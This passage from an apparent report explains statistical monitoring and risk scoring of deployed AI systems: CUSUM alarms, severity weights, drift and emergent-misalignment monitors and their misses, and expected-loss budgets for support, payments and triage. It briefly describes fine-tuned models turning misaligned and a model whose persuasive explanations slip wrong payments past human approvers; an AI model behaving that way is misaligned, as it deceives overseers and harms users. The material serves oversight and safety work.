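Before applying these weights, the operator has to scale the expected error counts to the number of conversations, because 20% more conversations in December will bring about 2,000 extra minor errors, or 20 standard deviations, even if nothing is wrong with the system. Errors may also come in batches, for instance when an outdated web page leads to many wrong opening times. If every error came in a batch of 100, the standard deviation of the monthly count would be 1,000 instead of 100. A doubling would still stand out, but the operator should then apply the weights to batches instead of single errors.

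### The CUSUM rule

A monthly check throws away last month's evidence. Adding up all the evidence since launch has the opposite problem. As *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains, the sum drifts downwards for as long as nothing has changed, so after a good year it could take a long time to climb back. The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed, avoids this by never letting the sum fall below zero. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) gives the rule in a form that is easy to apply:

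1. Start the running sum at zero.
2. After each period, calculate the evidence from that period's counts.
3. Add it to the running sum, and if the result is negative, set the sum to zero.
4. Raise the alarm when the sum reaches a threshold.

Suppose the operator wants to catch an update that raises both error rates by 10%. The assistant makes about 333 errors a day, nearly all of them minor. Each error adds ln 1.1, or 0.095, to the evidence, and the operator subtracts 33.3 a day. The evidence therefore changes by an average of −1.6 a day before the update and +1.6 a day after it. In the example below, the rates rise at the start of day 4 and the threshold is 5.9.

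| Day | Errors | Evidence from the day | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 355 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 318 | −3.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 371 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 352 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 384 | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| 7 | 369 | 1.8 | 7.3, alarm |

No single day here is alarming, since a count of 384 is less than three standard deviations above normal. The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains that the rule amounts to estimating the most likely date of the change and adding up the evidence since then. In the table, that date is day 4, the day after the sum was last zero.

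A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer detection delay. With a threshold of h, the average time to a false alarm is at least e^h periods, so a threshold of 5.9 allows at most about one a year. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives an approximation for the delay, which gets more accurate as false alarms become rarer:

delay ≈ ln(average time to a false alarm) ÷ average evidence per period after the change

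For one false alarm a year, this gives 5.9 ÷ 1.6, or about 3.7 days. For one every ten years, it gives 5.1 days. The operator can therefore cut false alarms tenfold by accepting an alarm that comes about a day and a half later.

By the same formula, if both rates double, minor errors supply about 3,900 units of evidence a month and severe failures about 0.39. The formula gives a wait of about a year before an alarm for an operator who checks only severe failures each month and accepts one false alarm in ten years. It overstates the delay when evidence comes this slowly, but the true wait is still many months.

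The severity-weighted total would need about 2,500 times as many days as the count to give equally strong evidence of the 10% rise, or more than 25 years instead of four days. This is because the rise changes the weighted total very little relative to its day-to-day variation.

CUSUM is also formally the best rule by one standard. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains that no rule gives the shortest delay for every possible date of the change at a given false alarm rate. In 1971 Lorden proposed minimising the worst-case delay, and CUSUM turned out to do this exactly.

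That result assumes the operator knows both the old rates and the new ones. The operator can easily estimate the old rates from past use but has to guess the new ones. A rule designed for a 10% rise will detect a doubling within a day. If the true rise is less than about 5%, though, the average evidence stays negative and the sum keeps returning to zero. An operator who cares about small rises can run a second CUSUM with smaller weights, though this will cause some extra false alarms.

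### Severity and the cost of delay

Severity still matters to the alarm because it determines how much harm each day of delay does. Suppose a false alarm costs F, a faulty update arrives with probability r on any day, and the fault adds C to the expected loss each day until someone notices. Let D be the average evidence per day after the change. If the time to a false alarm is about e^h days, the average cost per day is roughly

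F × e^(−h) + r × C × h ÷ D

The first term falls as the threshold rises and the second term grows. The total is lowest when

h = ln(F × D ÷ (r × C))

Severity enters only through C. Suppose an update that raises every rate by 10% arrives every 200 days on average, and a false alarm is as bad as 1,000 minor errors. The table shows what happens if the operator revises the severity of a severe failure.

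| Severity of a severe failure | Extra loss per day | Best threshold | Days between false alarms | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 67 | 8.5 | 4,800 | 5.3 |
| 100,000 | 367 | 6.8 | 880 | 4.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,367 | 4.6 | 96 | 2.8 |

The weights on the events are the same in all three rows. Nearly all the evidence comes from minor errors, even in the last two rows, where severe failures cause nearly all the harm from waiting. When severe failures are a hundred times worse, the delay only halves, and false alarms come every three months instead of every 13 years. To react much faster, the operator needs better evidence, for example from checking more conversations or finding an event that responds more strongly to the fault.

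None of this helps if severe failures become more common while minor errors don't. The operator then has to rely on the severe failures alone, and should investigate each one for its own sake, even though a single case is weak evidence of a change.

### A simulation with early warning built in

Whether AI systems give early signs of trouble is an empirical question, and there is much less evidence on it than there is for trucks. de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, compared two monitors in a simulation. All three work at the AI lab of the bank Santander, and they were interested in groups of AI agents that make financial decisions. One monitor tracked how often the agents took a prohibited action. The other compared the whole pattern of their actions with the expected pattern:

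M₂ = 1 − (Jensen–Shannon divergence ÷ ln 2)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much two distributions differ. It is 0 if they are identical and ln 2 if they don't overlap at all, so M₂ runs from 1 down to 0. If agents should approve half of their cases and refer the rest to a person, but start approving 70%, M₂ falls only to 0.97. The alarm threshold therefore has to be based on normal data rather than on what looks low.

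Like a detection weight, M₂ doesn't depend on severity. A shift between two harmless actions lowers it as much as an equal shift between a harmless action and a prohibited one. Unlike CUSUM, M₂ doesn't require guessing what the fault will look like.

Each simulated run had 300 steps of 400 decisions, and each decision fell into one of eight categories. One category was prohibited and normally made up about 1% of decisions. In half of the 200 runs, the agents' behaviour began to drift at some point between steps 60 and 139. For the first 70 steps of drift, only the mix of permitted actions changed. After that, the prohibited share climbed towards 35%, and the researchers counted a violation once it passed 10%. They set both monitors to raise false alarms in at most 5% of the runs without drift.

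The pattern monitor gave warning a median of 65 steps before the violation, compared with 12 for the monitor that counted prohibited actions. Both eventually separated the drifting runs from the others perfectly.

The result follows almost directly from the design. During the first 70 steps of drift, the rate of prohibited actions doesn't change, so counting them can't reveal the drift. If the first phase had lasted 10 steps, most of the pattern monitor's advantage would have disappeared. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that a pattern monitor can warn earlier when the pattern changes first.

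The runs without drift were also an unusually easy test. At a real bank, M₂ would also fall when interest rates move or a new product launches, because these change the mix of decisions. de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that M₂ may react to harmless changes and can miss harms that leave the overall mix unchanged. They propose a field trial comparing it with simpler methods, including a version of CUSUM that tracks several counts at once.

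### Fine-tuning runs where the warning rarely came early

*Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) found much less advance warning in real language models. The study looked at fine-tuning, which is further training on a specialised set of examples. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice, for example, can make a model give dangerous answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. The researchers wanted to detect it from the model's internal activity, without generating and grading answers throughout training.

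The researchers first identified seven directions in each model's internal activity, for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Every 10 training steps, they gave the model 115 neutral prompts and measured how far its activity had moved along each direction. A statistical model then predicted the share of misaligned answers from these seven measurements. They had fitted this statistical model to earlier fine-tuning runs in which they had graded the answers. A predicted share above 6% raised an alarm.

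The tests covered four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and used three sets of training examples that were not used for calibration. The best version of the method missed 4 of the 217 checkpoints at which the model was actually above 6%, and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 251.

In 24 of the 36 test runs, the model crossed the 6% line at some point.

| Alarm | Runs |
|---|---|
| Before the crossing | 4 |
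| At the same checkpoint | 16 |
| After the crossing | 4 |

The mean lead was 0.4 training steps and the median was zero. Checkpoints were 10 steps apart, so the mean amounts to a net gain of about one checkpoint across all 24 runs. The lead also varied with the training data. When the models learned risky financial advice, the alarm came an average of 10 steps early for Llama and 3.3 steps early for Qwen, but Mistral and Gemma had no average lead. Given the overall mean, alarms must have come about 2.5 steps late on average for the other harmful set, which contained subtle misinformation.

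Nghiem and colleagues conclude that the monitor is mainly a way to decide, using few resources, when to run a full behavioural test. All five false alarms came in runs that later crossed the line, and none came in the 12 safe runs. With so few safe runs, though, their true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 22% at 95% confidence.

The study also shows why a monitor should look for a particular kind of change. In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned each model on dangerous advice about extreme sports, and separately on harmless answers to the same questions. For Llama, the harmless training moved the internal activity 72% as far as the dangerous training did, so a monitor that measured only distance could easily confuse the two. The monitor that used all seven directions missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the safe ones.

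Those learned weights depend heavily on the examples used to calibrate them. Removing both the harmful-advice data and the extreme-sports data from the calibration raised the share of dangerous checkpoints that the monitor missed to 68%. A monitor calibrated on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. After recalibration on that model, it missed 16%. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began. An operator would therefore need records of past failures in a similar system, much as FMCSA needed crash records to test its violation weights.

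### Guarantees against ever raising a false alarm

CUSUM is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. Repeating an ordinary statistical test is worse, since 30 independent daily tests with a 5% error rate have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm. "Anytime-valid" methods limit the probability of any false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method for cases where people can check only a few answers. Before launch, the operator checks a sample of answers and calculates an upper bound on the normal risk. After launch, a second model labels many more answers than people can, and the operator uses the human labels to correct that model's bias. For example, suppose the second model flags errors in 6% of the human-checked sample, where people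 find 9%. If it flags errors in 8% of the unchecked answers, the corrected estimate is 8 + 3 = 11%. The alarm sounds when a lower bound on the average risk since launch exceeds the upper bound on normal risk by more than a set tolerance.

If the average risk since launch never exceeds the normal risk by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm stays at or below a limit the operator chooses. Zhang and colleagues set this limit at 25% in most of their experiments. The guarantee holds no matter how the data change over time or how poor the second model's labels are. It assumes that the loss on each answer lies between 0 and 1, that samples are independent, and that some human labels arrive in every round. Independence is doubtful when many users copy the same jailbreak.

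The guarantee doesn't cover missed or late alarms. In a test with a small language model answering questions, the questions became harder at step 200. The average risk crossed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500. With only the human labels, it came at about step 530. The quality of the second model mattered more. The average alarm time ranged from step 450 with the strongest labeller to step 509 with the weakest.

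Part of the delay comes from averaging over the whole period since launch. When the risk in this test jumped at once after 200 good steps, the average took 80 steps to cross the limit. After 2,000 good steps, it would take 800. A long safe record makes the monitor slower, and CUSUM prevents this by resetting at zero. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, monitor the current risk instead of the average. They also control false alarms with few assumptions about the data, but can limit the detection delay only under some conditions.

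Severity weights are awkward here too, because losses must lie between 0 and 1. The operator of the assistant would have to score a severe failure as 1 and a minor error as 0.0001, which makes the expected loss per conversation 0.000002. With a million checked conversations, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that uses only the range of the losses, has a margin of about 0.0012 at 95% confidence, or about 600 times the expected loss. If every error counts as 1, the expected loss is 0.01 and the same margin is only 12% of it. Bounds that take the variance into account give smaller margins, but the severe failures are still too rare to measure well.

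### CENTRY: theorems and a worked example

*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a more ambitious system that would estimate risk, detect changes and respond to them. It defines risk as expected loss, but the monitor never observes the losses or their probabilities. Instead, the monitor predicts how an AI system will behave, measures how surprising the actual behaviour is, and infers hidden levels of risk from the system's data, hardware and model. It can then change the AI system, for instance by switching off an unreliable source of information.

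One theorem sets an upper limit on the average detection delay, and another sets one on the probability of a false alarm at any given step. With a threshold three standard deviations above the normal level, for example, the false-alarm limit is about 0.6% per step. Both theorems assume that risk follows a simple linear process with normally distributed noise. The delay theorem also assumes that the risk's new behaviour is known from the moment it changes, which removes most of the difficulty because an operator with that information would hardly need an alarm.

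In the worked example, a drug-information assistant for clinicians confidently answers a question about combining two drugs, without citing a source or suggesting a review. The monitor had given such answers a probability of 4%, so the surprise is −ln 0.04 = 3.2, above the threshold of 2.5. The monitor infers a problem with the data and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may give a confident answer. Banerjee and Raju chose all the numbers for illustration. If the 4% were accurate, the assistant would trigger this check on 1 in 25 answers even in normal operation.

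An event's surprise depends only on how rare the event was before, so it doesn't measure how strongly the event indicates a fault. For the assistant with a million conversations a month, a severe failure has a surprise of 13.8 and a minor error 4.6, even when their detection weights are equal. Banerjee and Raju suggest testing CENTRY by degrading a system's data, hardware or model and recording the detection delay and the false alarms, but they haven't yet reported such a test.

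## One model in three settings: fitting the score to the deployment

An AI model's error usually does no harm until somebody acts on it, and the damage depends on what they were using the model for. A model that sometimes gives customers the wrong opening time could, in other jobs and with the same error rate, send a company's money to the wrong account or tell a heart-attack patient to wait until morning. An operator who moves a model to a different job therefore needs a new risk score, even if the model hasn't changed.

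Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, split the expected loss into three factors:

expected loss per task = P(failure) × P(harm if there is a failure) × mean severity of a harm

The middle factor, here called the harm share, depends on what can stop an error from causing harm, such as a spending limit or a human reviewer. In Srivastava and Sah's invented example, a lender's AI makes errors in 3% of its 1,000 loan decisions a month, and each harmful error costs $50,000. If 85% of errors go through unchecked, the expected loss is $1,275,000 a month. If human reviewers catch 85% of errors, the expected loss is $225,000 a month, even though the model makes just as many errors.

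Suppose a model fails in 1 of every 1,000 tasks in each of three settings. This rate and the other figures in the table are invented.

| Setting | Tasks a month | Failures a month | Harm share | Harms a month | Mean severity | Expected loss a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support desk | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | €20 | €2,000 |
| Payments agent | 10,000 | 10 | 2% | 0.2 | €50,000 | €10,000 |
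| Clinical triage | 5,000 | 5 | 0.5% | 0.025 | €2,000,000 | €50,000 |

The support desk has 200 times as many failures as clinical triage, where the model decides how urgently patients need care, but only 4% of the expected loss.

### Evidence for each factor

The *R-BED* framework (Srivastava, November 2026) builds the split into a procedure for deciding whether to deploy a system. It applies all three factors to the whole system, including its tools, permissions and safeguards. It drops the original split's assumption that a model fails equally often no matter how much it does unsupervised. It also accounts separately for misuse and for harm from a system that works as intended, since a support desk can apply an unfair refund policy without making any errors.

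Each factor needs different evidence. The failure rate comes from tests on tasks that resemble real use, and the severity comes from evidence about consequences. The harm share requires tests in which a failure has already happened and the safeguards have to keep it from causing harm.

The support desk's ordinary records are enough to estimate its harm share. With 1,000 failures a month, one month's data would put the share between about 8% and 12%. Showing with 95% confidence that the payments agent's harm share is at most 2% would take 149 failures in a row without harm, or 15 months of data. For triage, showing a harm share of at most 0.5% would take about 600 such failures, or ten years.

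Testers can get an answer sooner by causing failures on purpose. In R-BED's invented example, a support agent can issue refunds, and testers try to make it exceed its refund limit. None of 25 forced attempts succeeds, but the true success rate could still be as high as 13.7%, above the 10% the operator had decided to accept. The operator adds an independent check on the server, and an independent reviewer sees no successes in 60 attempts, which lowers the upper bound to 6%. If the payments agent had only that much evidence, its expected loss could be as high as €30,000 a month instead of €10,000.

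Multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards can make the harm share look too low. Suppose a spending limit misses 10% of the payments agent's failures and a human approver misses 20%. If they miss failures independently, 2% get past both. But if the approver always misses the failures the limit misses, 10% get through, and the expected loss is €50,000. Srivastava recommends using the higher figure unless someone has shown that the safeguards fail independently.

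A single accident isn't enough to estimate a failure rate. Srivastava and Sah try to estimate one from Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a software update. They divide the loss by an assumed harm share of 0.9 and a maximum exposure of $500 million, and conclude that the update had a 98% chance of failing. This treats the actual loss as the expected loss, but the failure would have lost the firm the same $440 million even if its probability had been 1 in 100.

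The triage figures probably understate failures. The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found that AI tools rated 2% to 17.2% of cases as less urgent than they were. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, a study of OpenAI's consumer health tool, reports the same error in 52% of emergencies, though its 60 cases were written as a stress test.

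Even a 2% failure rate is 20 times the rate in the table, so the loss would stay at €50,000 only if the harm share were 1 in 4,000. No study in the review reported a serious injury or death due to AI triage, but the three that counted such errors found only 174 in total. Even if the researchers had followed up all of those patients, the harm share could still be 1.7%, about 70 times the required 1 in 4,000. The €50,000 therefore helps show how the method works, but a hospital would need much better evidence before relying on such a figure.

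### Harm classes, budgets and alarms

A mean severity hides the difference between common small losses and rare large ones, so each operator should classify harms by severity. Healthcare operators can use the World Health Organization's classes of none, mild, moderate, severe and death, which clinicians used to sort errors in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026). Where two clinicians disagreed, the researchers used the more severe label, which is cautious but raises the severity ratings. For other kinds of deployment, MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* has 13 categories of harm with five levels each.

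These classes reproduce the expected losses above.

| Setting | Harm | Cases a month | Severity | Expected loss a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support desk | Wasted time | 90 | €10 | €900 |
| Support desk | Wrong refund or missed deadline | 10 | €60 | €600 |
| Support desk | Disclosure of private data | 0.1 | €5,000 | €500 |
| Payments agent | Wrong payment, mostly recovered | 0.16 | €12,500 | €2,000 |
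| Payments agent | Large payment lost | 0.04 | €200,000 | €8,000 |
| Clinical triage | Lasting injury | 0.02 | €500,000 | €10,000 |
| Clinical triage | Death | 0.005 | €8,000,000 | €40,000 |

Each operator also needs a limit on the expected loss, an alarm for frequent harms, a severity gate and some precursors to count. Reasonable choices might be:

| Setting | Loss budget a month | Alarm for frequent harms | Investigate every case of | Precursors to count |
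|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support desk | €5,000 | Over 130 harms a month | Disclosed private data | Reopened tickets, answers that contradict company policy |
| Payments agent | €20,000 | Over 130 valid payments held up a month | Unauthorized payment above €100,000 | Wrong payments that a safeguard stopped |
| Clinical triage | €60,000 | Over 460 patients a month sent to hospital unnecessarily | Death or lasting injury after non-urgent advice | Cases that a clinician moved to a more urgent level |

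The operator should compare the budget with an expected loss calculated from the three factors, not with last month's actual loss. In triage, 97.5% of months would have no harm from a missed emergency, and the others would cost at least €500,000, so judging by a month's actual loss would nearly always make the system look either perfect or disastrous.

The budget should also depend on what would happen without the AI. If emergencies missed by the nurses who would otherwise do the work cause an expected loss of €70,000 a month, replacing them with this model would reduce that loss by €20,000. For a similar reason, *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of medical advice from AI, includes a comparison with doing nothing.

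Frequent harms need a separate alarm because they may not appear in the loss from failures at all. The triage table counts only missed emergencies. In the review, the lowest rate of the opposite error, rating a patient as too urgent, was 8%, and in that study 60% of those patients intended to follow the advice. At an invented €100 per unnecessary visit, the expected loss for 5,000 patients is

0.08 × 0.60 × €100 × 5,000 = €24,000 a month

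This is about half the loss from missed emergencies and would need its own budget. The model would overrate the urgency of about 400 patients a month, with a standard deviation of about 19, so the alarm at 460 is about three standard deviations above normal. The support desk's alarm follows the same rule, with a normal level of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The payments operator could use the same alarm level as the support desk if safeguards normally delay about 100 valid payments a month.

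The severity gates apply regardless of how well the safeguards work. Srivastava likewise classes a harm as high-consequence if it is severe or irreversible, even when a safeguard makes it less likely. R-BED also requires at least one "stress scenario" for such a harm, an account of the losses in a severe but plausible case, with no probability attached.

Precursors are most useful where harm is rarest. The payments agent fails about ten times a month but causes harm only once every five months, so the blocked payments are nearly all the evidence its operator will get. Each one's weight as evidence depends on its detection weight, not its cost in euros. A triage operator also has to look for things the model left out. According to *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026), omissions accounted for over 80% of the severe errors in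 the NOHARM test. Patients rarely complain about a test that nobody mentioned, so clinicians have to check a sample of ordinary-looking cases.

### Varying the severe weight

The most severe class in each setting has the least certain weight. A sensitivity test varies that weight to see which decisions change. Suppose each operator can also add a human check that halves the harm share, at a monthly cost of €1,500 for the support desk, €3,000 for payments and €20,000 for triage.

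| Setting | Loss at a tenth of the weight | Loss at the original weight | Loss at ten times the weight | Over budget if a severe case costs more than | Extra check worth buying if it costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support desk | €1,550 | €2,000 | €6,500 | €35,000 | €15,000 |
| Payments agent | €2,800 | €10,000 | €82,000 | €450,000 | €100,000 |
| Clinical triage | €14,000 | €50,000 | €410,000 | €10 million | €6 million |

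At the original weight, all three systems are within budget, and the extra check is worth adding for payments and triage. Cutting the weight to a tenth keeps every system within budget but makes the check not worth adding for any of them, while raising it tenfold puts every system over budget and makes the check worth adding for all three.

The last two columns are more useful than the losses because people can discuss whether a severe case is really that bad. The support desk's operator can be fairly relaxed, since the assumed value of a data disclosure would have to be seven times too low before the system exceeded its budget. The triage decision is much less secure because its budget allows for a death valued at up to €10 million, which falls within the US Department of Transportation's test range of $5.4 million to $13.4 million. A hospital could approve or reject the same system depending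 on which value in that range it used.

If all three severe weights change by the same factor, triage still has the largest loss and the support desk the smallest. If only the payments weight changes, payments overtakes triage once a large lost payment costs more than €1.2 million. The alarms for frequent harms depend on counts, so they don't change. The severity gates don't change either, provided the operator defines them by what happened. The payments gate, for example, uses the amount of the payment, which doesn't depend on the weight given to losing it.

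### Putting a weight on harm that has no price

The payments operator can measure most severities from the amounts on a bank statement, but a hospital has no such record for a patient who loses the use of an arm. Health researchers have for decades used "disability weights", which run from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Multiplying the weight by the years a person lives with a condition gives the healthy years lost.

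*Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* (Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey of the public in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. Most questions described two people with different conditions and asked which was healthier. People disagree more often about conditions that are close in severity, and a statistical model used this to turn the answers into distances between conditions.

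These comparisons can't show how bad a condition is relative to death, so the survey also used a trade-off question. One health programme prevents 1,000 people from getting a rapidly fatal illness, and another prevents between 1,500 and 10,000 people from getting a lifelong condition. Respondents chose the programme they thought had the greater benefit. If people find 4,000 cases of the condition as bad as 1,000 deaths, its weight is 1,000 ÷ 4,000, or 0.25.

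Answers to the trade-off question changed too little with the number of people helped or the severity of the condition. When the second programme helped 10,000 people instead of 1,500, the share who chose it rose by only 12 percentage points among the least educated respondents and 19 among the most educated. Haagsma and colleagues thought many people might be answering at random, so they took the scale from an earlier global study instead. The final weights run from 0.004, for mild anaemia or slightly blurred distance vision, to 0.677 for severe multiple sclerosis.

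The survey is therefore good evidence about which conditions people consider worse, but it adds no new evidence about how any of them compares with death, which is the comparison that matters most for a triage score.

Wording also affected the results. Profound intellectual disability got a weight of 0.213, lower than acute back pain at 0.275 or more. The descriptions left out the names of conditions to avoid stigma, and the question asked who was "healthier". Haagsma and colleagues suggest that some respondents may not have thought of a disability as an illness. Respondents were also not very consistent. They gave the same answer about 75% of the time when a pair was repeated, or 73% if the order was reversed, compared with 50% for guessing.

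*Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* (Haagsma and Charalampous, 2024) reports a later Dutch survey of 3,994 people that ranked conditions in nearly the same order as the European study. But 76 of the 140 comparable weights fell outside the European study's 95% intervals. As with other severity scales, people agree more about the order of conditions than about how much worse one is than another.

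Those distances affect the triage score. Suppose the typical lasting injury is moderate long-term damage from a stroke, lasting as many years as a death would take away. If a death is valued at €8 million, the injury is valued at €600,000 under the European weight of 0.075 and €824,000 under the Dutch weight of 0.103. The monthly triage loss is then €52,000 or about €56,500, respectively, both within budget. At the top of the Dutch interval, 0.146, the loss would be about €63,400, which is over budget.

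Researchers can ask trade-off questions about other kinds of harm. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) reports a survey that required 1,789 American adults to choose between pairs of values for AI, such as safety and honesty. They made the same choice about 79% of the time when the order was reversed, and they took longer over the pairs where their answers changed, which suggests those were close calls rather than careless mistakes. Researchers could use such questions to rank a loss of privacy against a loss of money, though converting the ranking into euros would raise the same problem as comparing illness with death.

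Srivastava's R-BED produces no combined score and never converts non-financial harms into money to add them to financial ones. It would instead record the probability that a failure leads to a harm of at least a given level. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) also avoids numerical severities and uses only the order in which people rank harms. Both approaches prevent false precision, but a hospital still has to decide whether an extra check is worth €20,000 a month. If it refuses to pay, it has put an upper limit on how much it values preventing the harm, and it seems better to state that value openly.

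### Who should choose the weights

A company that deploys an AI system benefits from a low score, and choosing low severities is one of the easiest forms of what Gasiola and colleagues call risk hacking. If the company values a death at €800,000 instead of €8 million, its triage loss drops from €50,000 to €14,000 without any change to the system.

Banks have had the same incentive. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) describes how they made their assets look less risky by choosing convenient assumptions for their own models. International rules now prevent a bank's own calculation from reducing its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what a standard method gives. Mehta proposes similar measures for AI: standard tables for the inputs, publication of both the company's own score and the standard one, and outside audits.

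If a regulator's standard weights gave the triage system a loss of €50,000, the same floor would make the company report at least €36,250. This is much better than €14,000, but the extra human check is worth buying only if the loss is above €40,000. The company could therefore still use its own weights to avoid paying for the check. For severe harms, it would be simpler to require the standard weights and let companies supply only the failure rates and harm shares, which auditors can check.

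Deciding who writes the standard table is harder. Haagsma and colleagues argue that the general public should value health states when the results guide public spending, and note that medical experts and the public give significantly different answers. An expert may know better what life with a condition is like, but has no special authority on how much a loss of privacy matters. It would be sensible for specialists to describe the consequences and for a representative group of the public, including people the system could harm, to weigh them. The operator should fix the weights and the budget before seeing the test results. R-BED has a similar rule for its thresholds. For severe harms, it also requires that the person who approves the system be neither its business owner nor the person who evaluated it.

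### Scaling weights with reach

Some proposals make a system's score rise automatically as it spreads. Mehta's "Effective Compute-at-Risk", published in July 2026, is

compute-at-risk = C × A × R

where C is the computing power used to train the model, A is its autonomy and R is its reach. A and R run from 0 to 1, with 1 for the most autonomous and most widely deployed models in the industry. In Mehta's example, a research agent inside an AI company has a C of 3 × 10²⁶ operations, an A of 0.70 and an R of 0.15, for a score of 3.15 × 10²⁵. Because the company hasn't disclosed everything, the regulator uses the upper ends of the ranges for A and R, 0.85 and 0.25. The score becomes 6.4 × 10²⁵, which puts the model in the strictest tier, above 5 × 10²⁵. Charging companies for secrecy in this way is a good idea, whatever one thinks of the formula.

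The measure would rank the three settings badly. All three use the same model, so C is the same. If reach is proportional to the number of tasks, the support desk has 100 times the reach of the payments agent. Even if the payments agent had ten times the autonomy, the support desk would score ten times higher, although its expected loss is a fifth as large. This isn't quite a fair test, because Mehta designed the measure for models that operate inside AI companies and might act against their developers' intentions. But it shows that compute and reach can't replace an estimate of severity.

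Another problem with measuring reach against the industry leader is that a model's score then depends on the leader's reach. If the most widely deployed model doubles its reach, the research agent's upper value for R falls from 0.25 to 0.125 and its score falls to 3.2 × 10²⁵. The agent leaves the strictest tier although nothing about it has changed. Mehta considers this re-anchoring appropriate for monitoring a whole industry, and it may help a regulator decide where to look first. But a valuation weight shouldn't work this way, because a death doesn't matter less when another company's product becomes popular.

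Expected loss already includes reach through exposure. If the payments agent handles twice as many payments, its expected loss doubles from €10,000 to €20,000. Doubling the severity as well would give €40,000 and count the growth twice.

Reach raises severity when a single fault affects many people at once. Suppose a faulty update could misdirect 100 payments before anyone noticed. The operator should list this as a separate harm, with the chance of the fault per update as its probability and the total for all 100 payments as its severity. If the agent then handles twice as many payments, the same fault could misdirect 200, so the severity of that harm should double.

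### Scaling weights with capability

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, suggest that harm may grow as models become more capable. If ε is the share of cases in which a model misbehaves and the harm from each case grows by a factor of r a year, then after t years

expected harm = ε × rᵗ

Suppose a model's misbehaviour halves every year while the harm per case triples. After three years, the model misbehaves an eighth as often but does 27 times as much harm each time, so the expected harm is about 3.4 times what it was. A developer who tracked only the rate would report steady progress. Fogelson and colleagues offer the formula as an illustration and don't estimate r.

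The same r would fit the three settings poorly. A wrong opening time wastes the same amount of a customer's time however capable the model is, and a heart attack is no more likely to be fatal when a better model misses it. The payments agent can't lose more than its spending limit. If the operator trusts a better model enough to raise that limit, the severity rises, and the operator can read the new maximum loss from the settings instead of guessing r.

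Capability is more likely to change the harm share. A better model may write more convincing explanations for its wrong payments, so the human approver stops fewer of them. R-BED handles such changes by recording which part of the system each piece of evidence depends on. In the refund example, a major change to the model invalidates the evidence that the refund limit holds, but not the results of a drill that timed how long problems took to detect. The payments operator could likewise keep its severity weights after an upgrade and repeat the forced failures. If 6% of failures now get past the safeguards instead of 2%, and the new model fails as often as the old one, the expected loss triples to €30,000 and the agent is over its budget.
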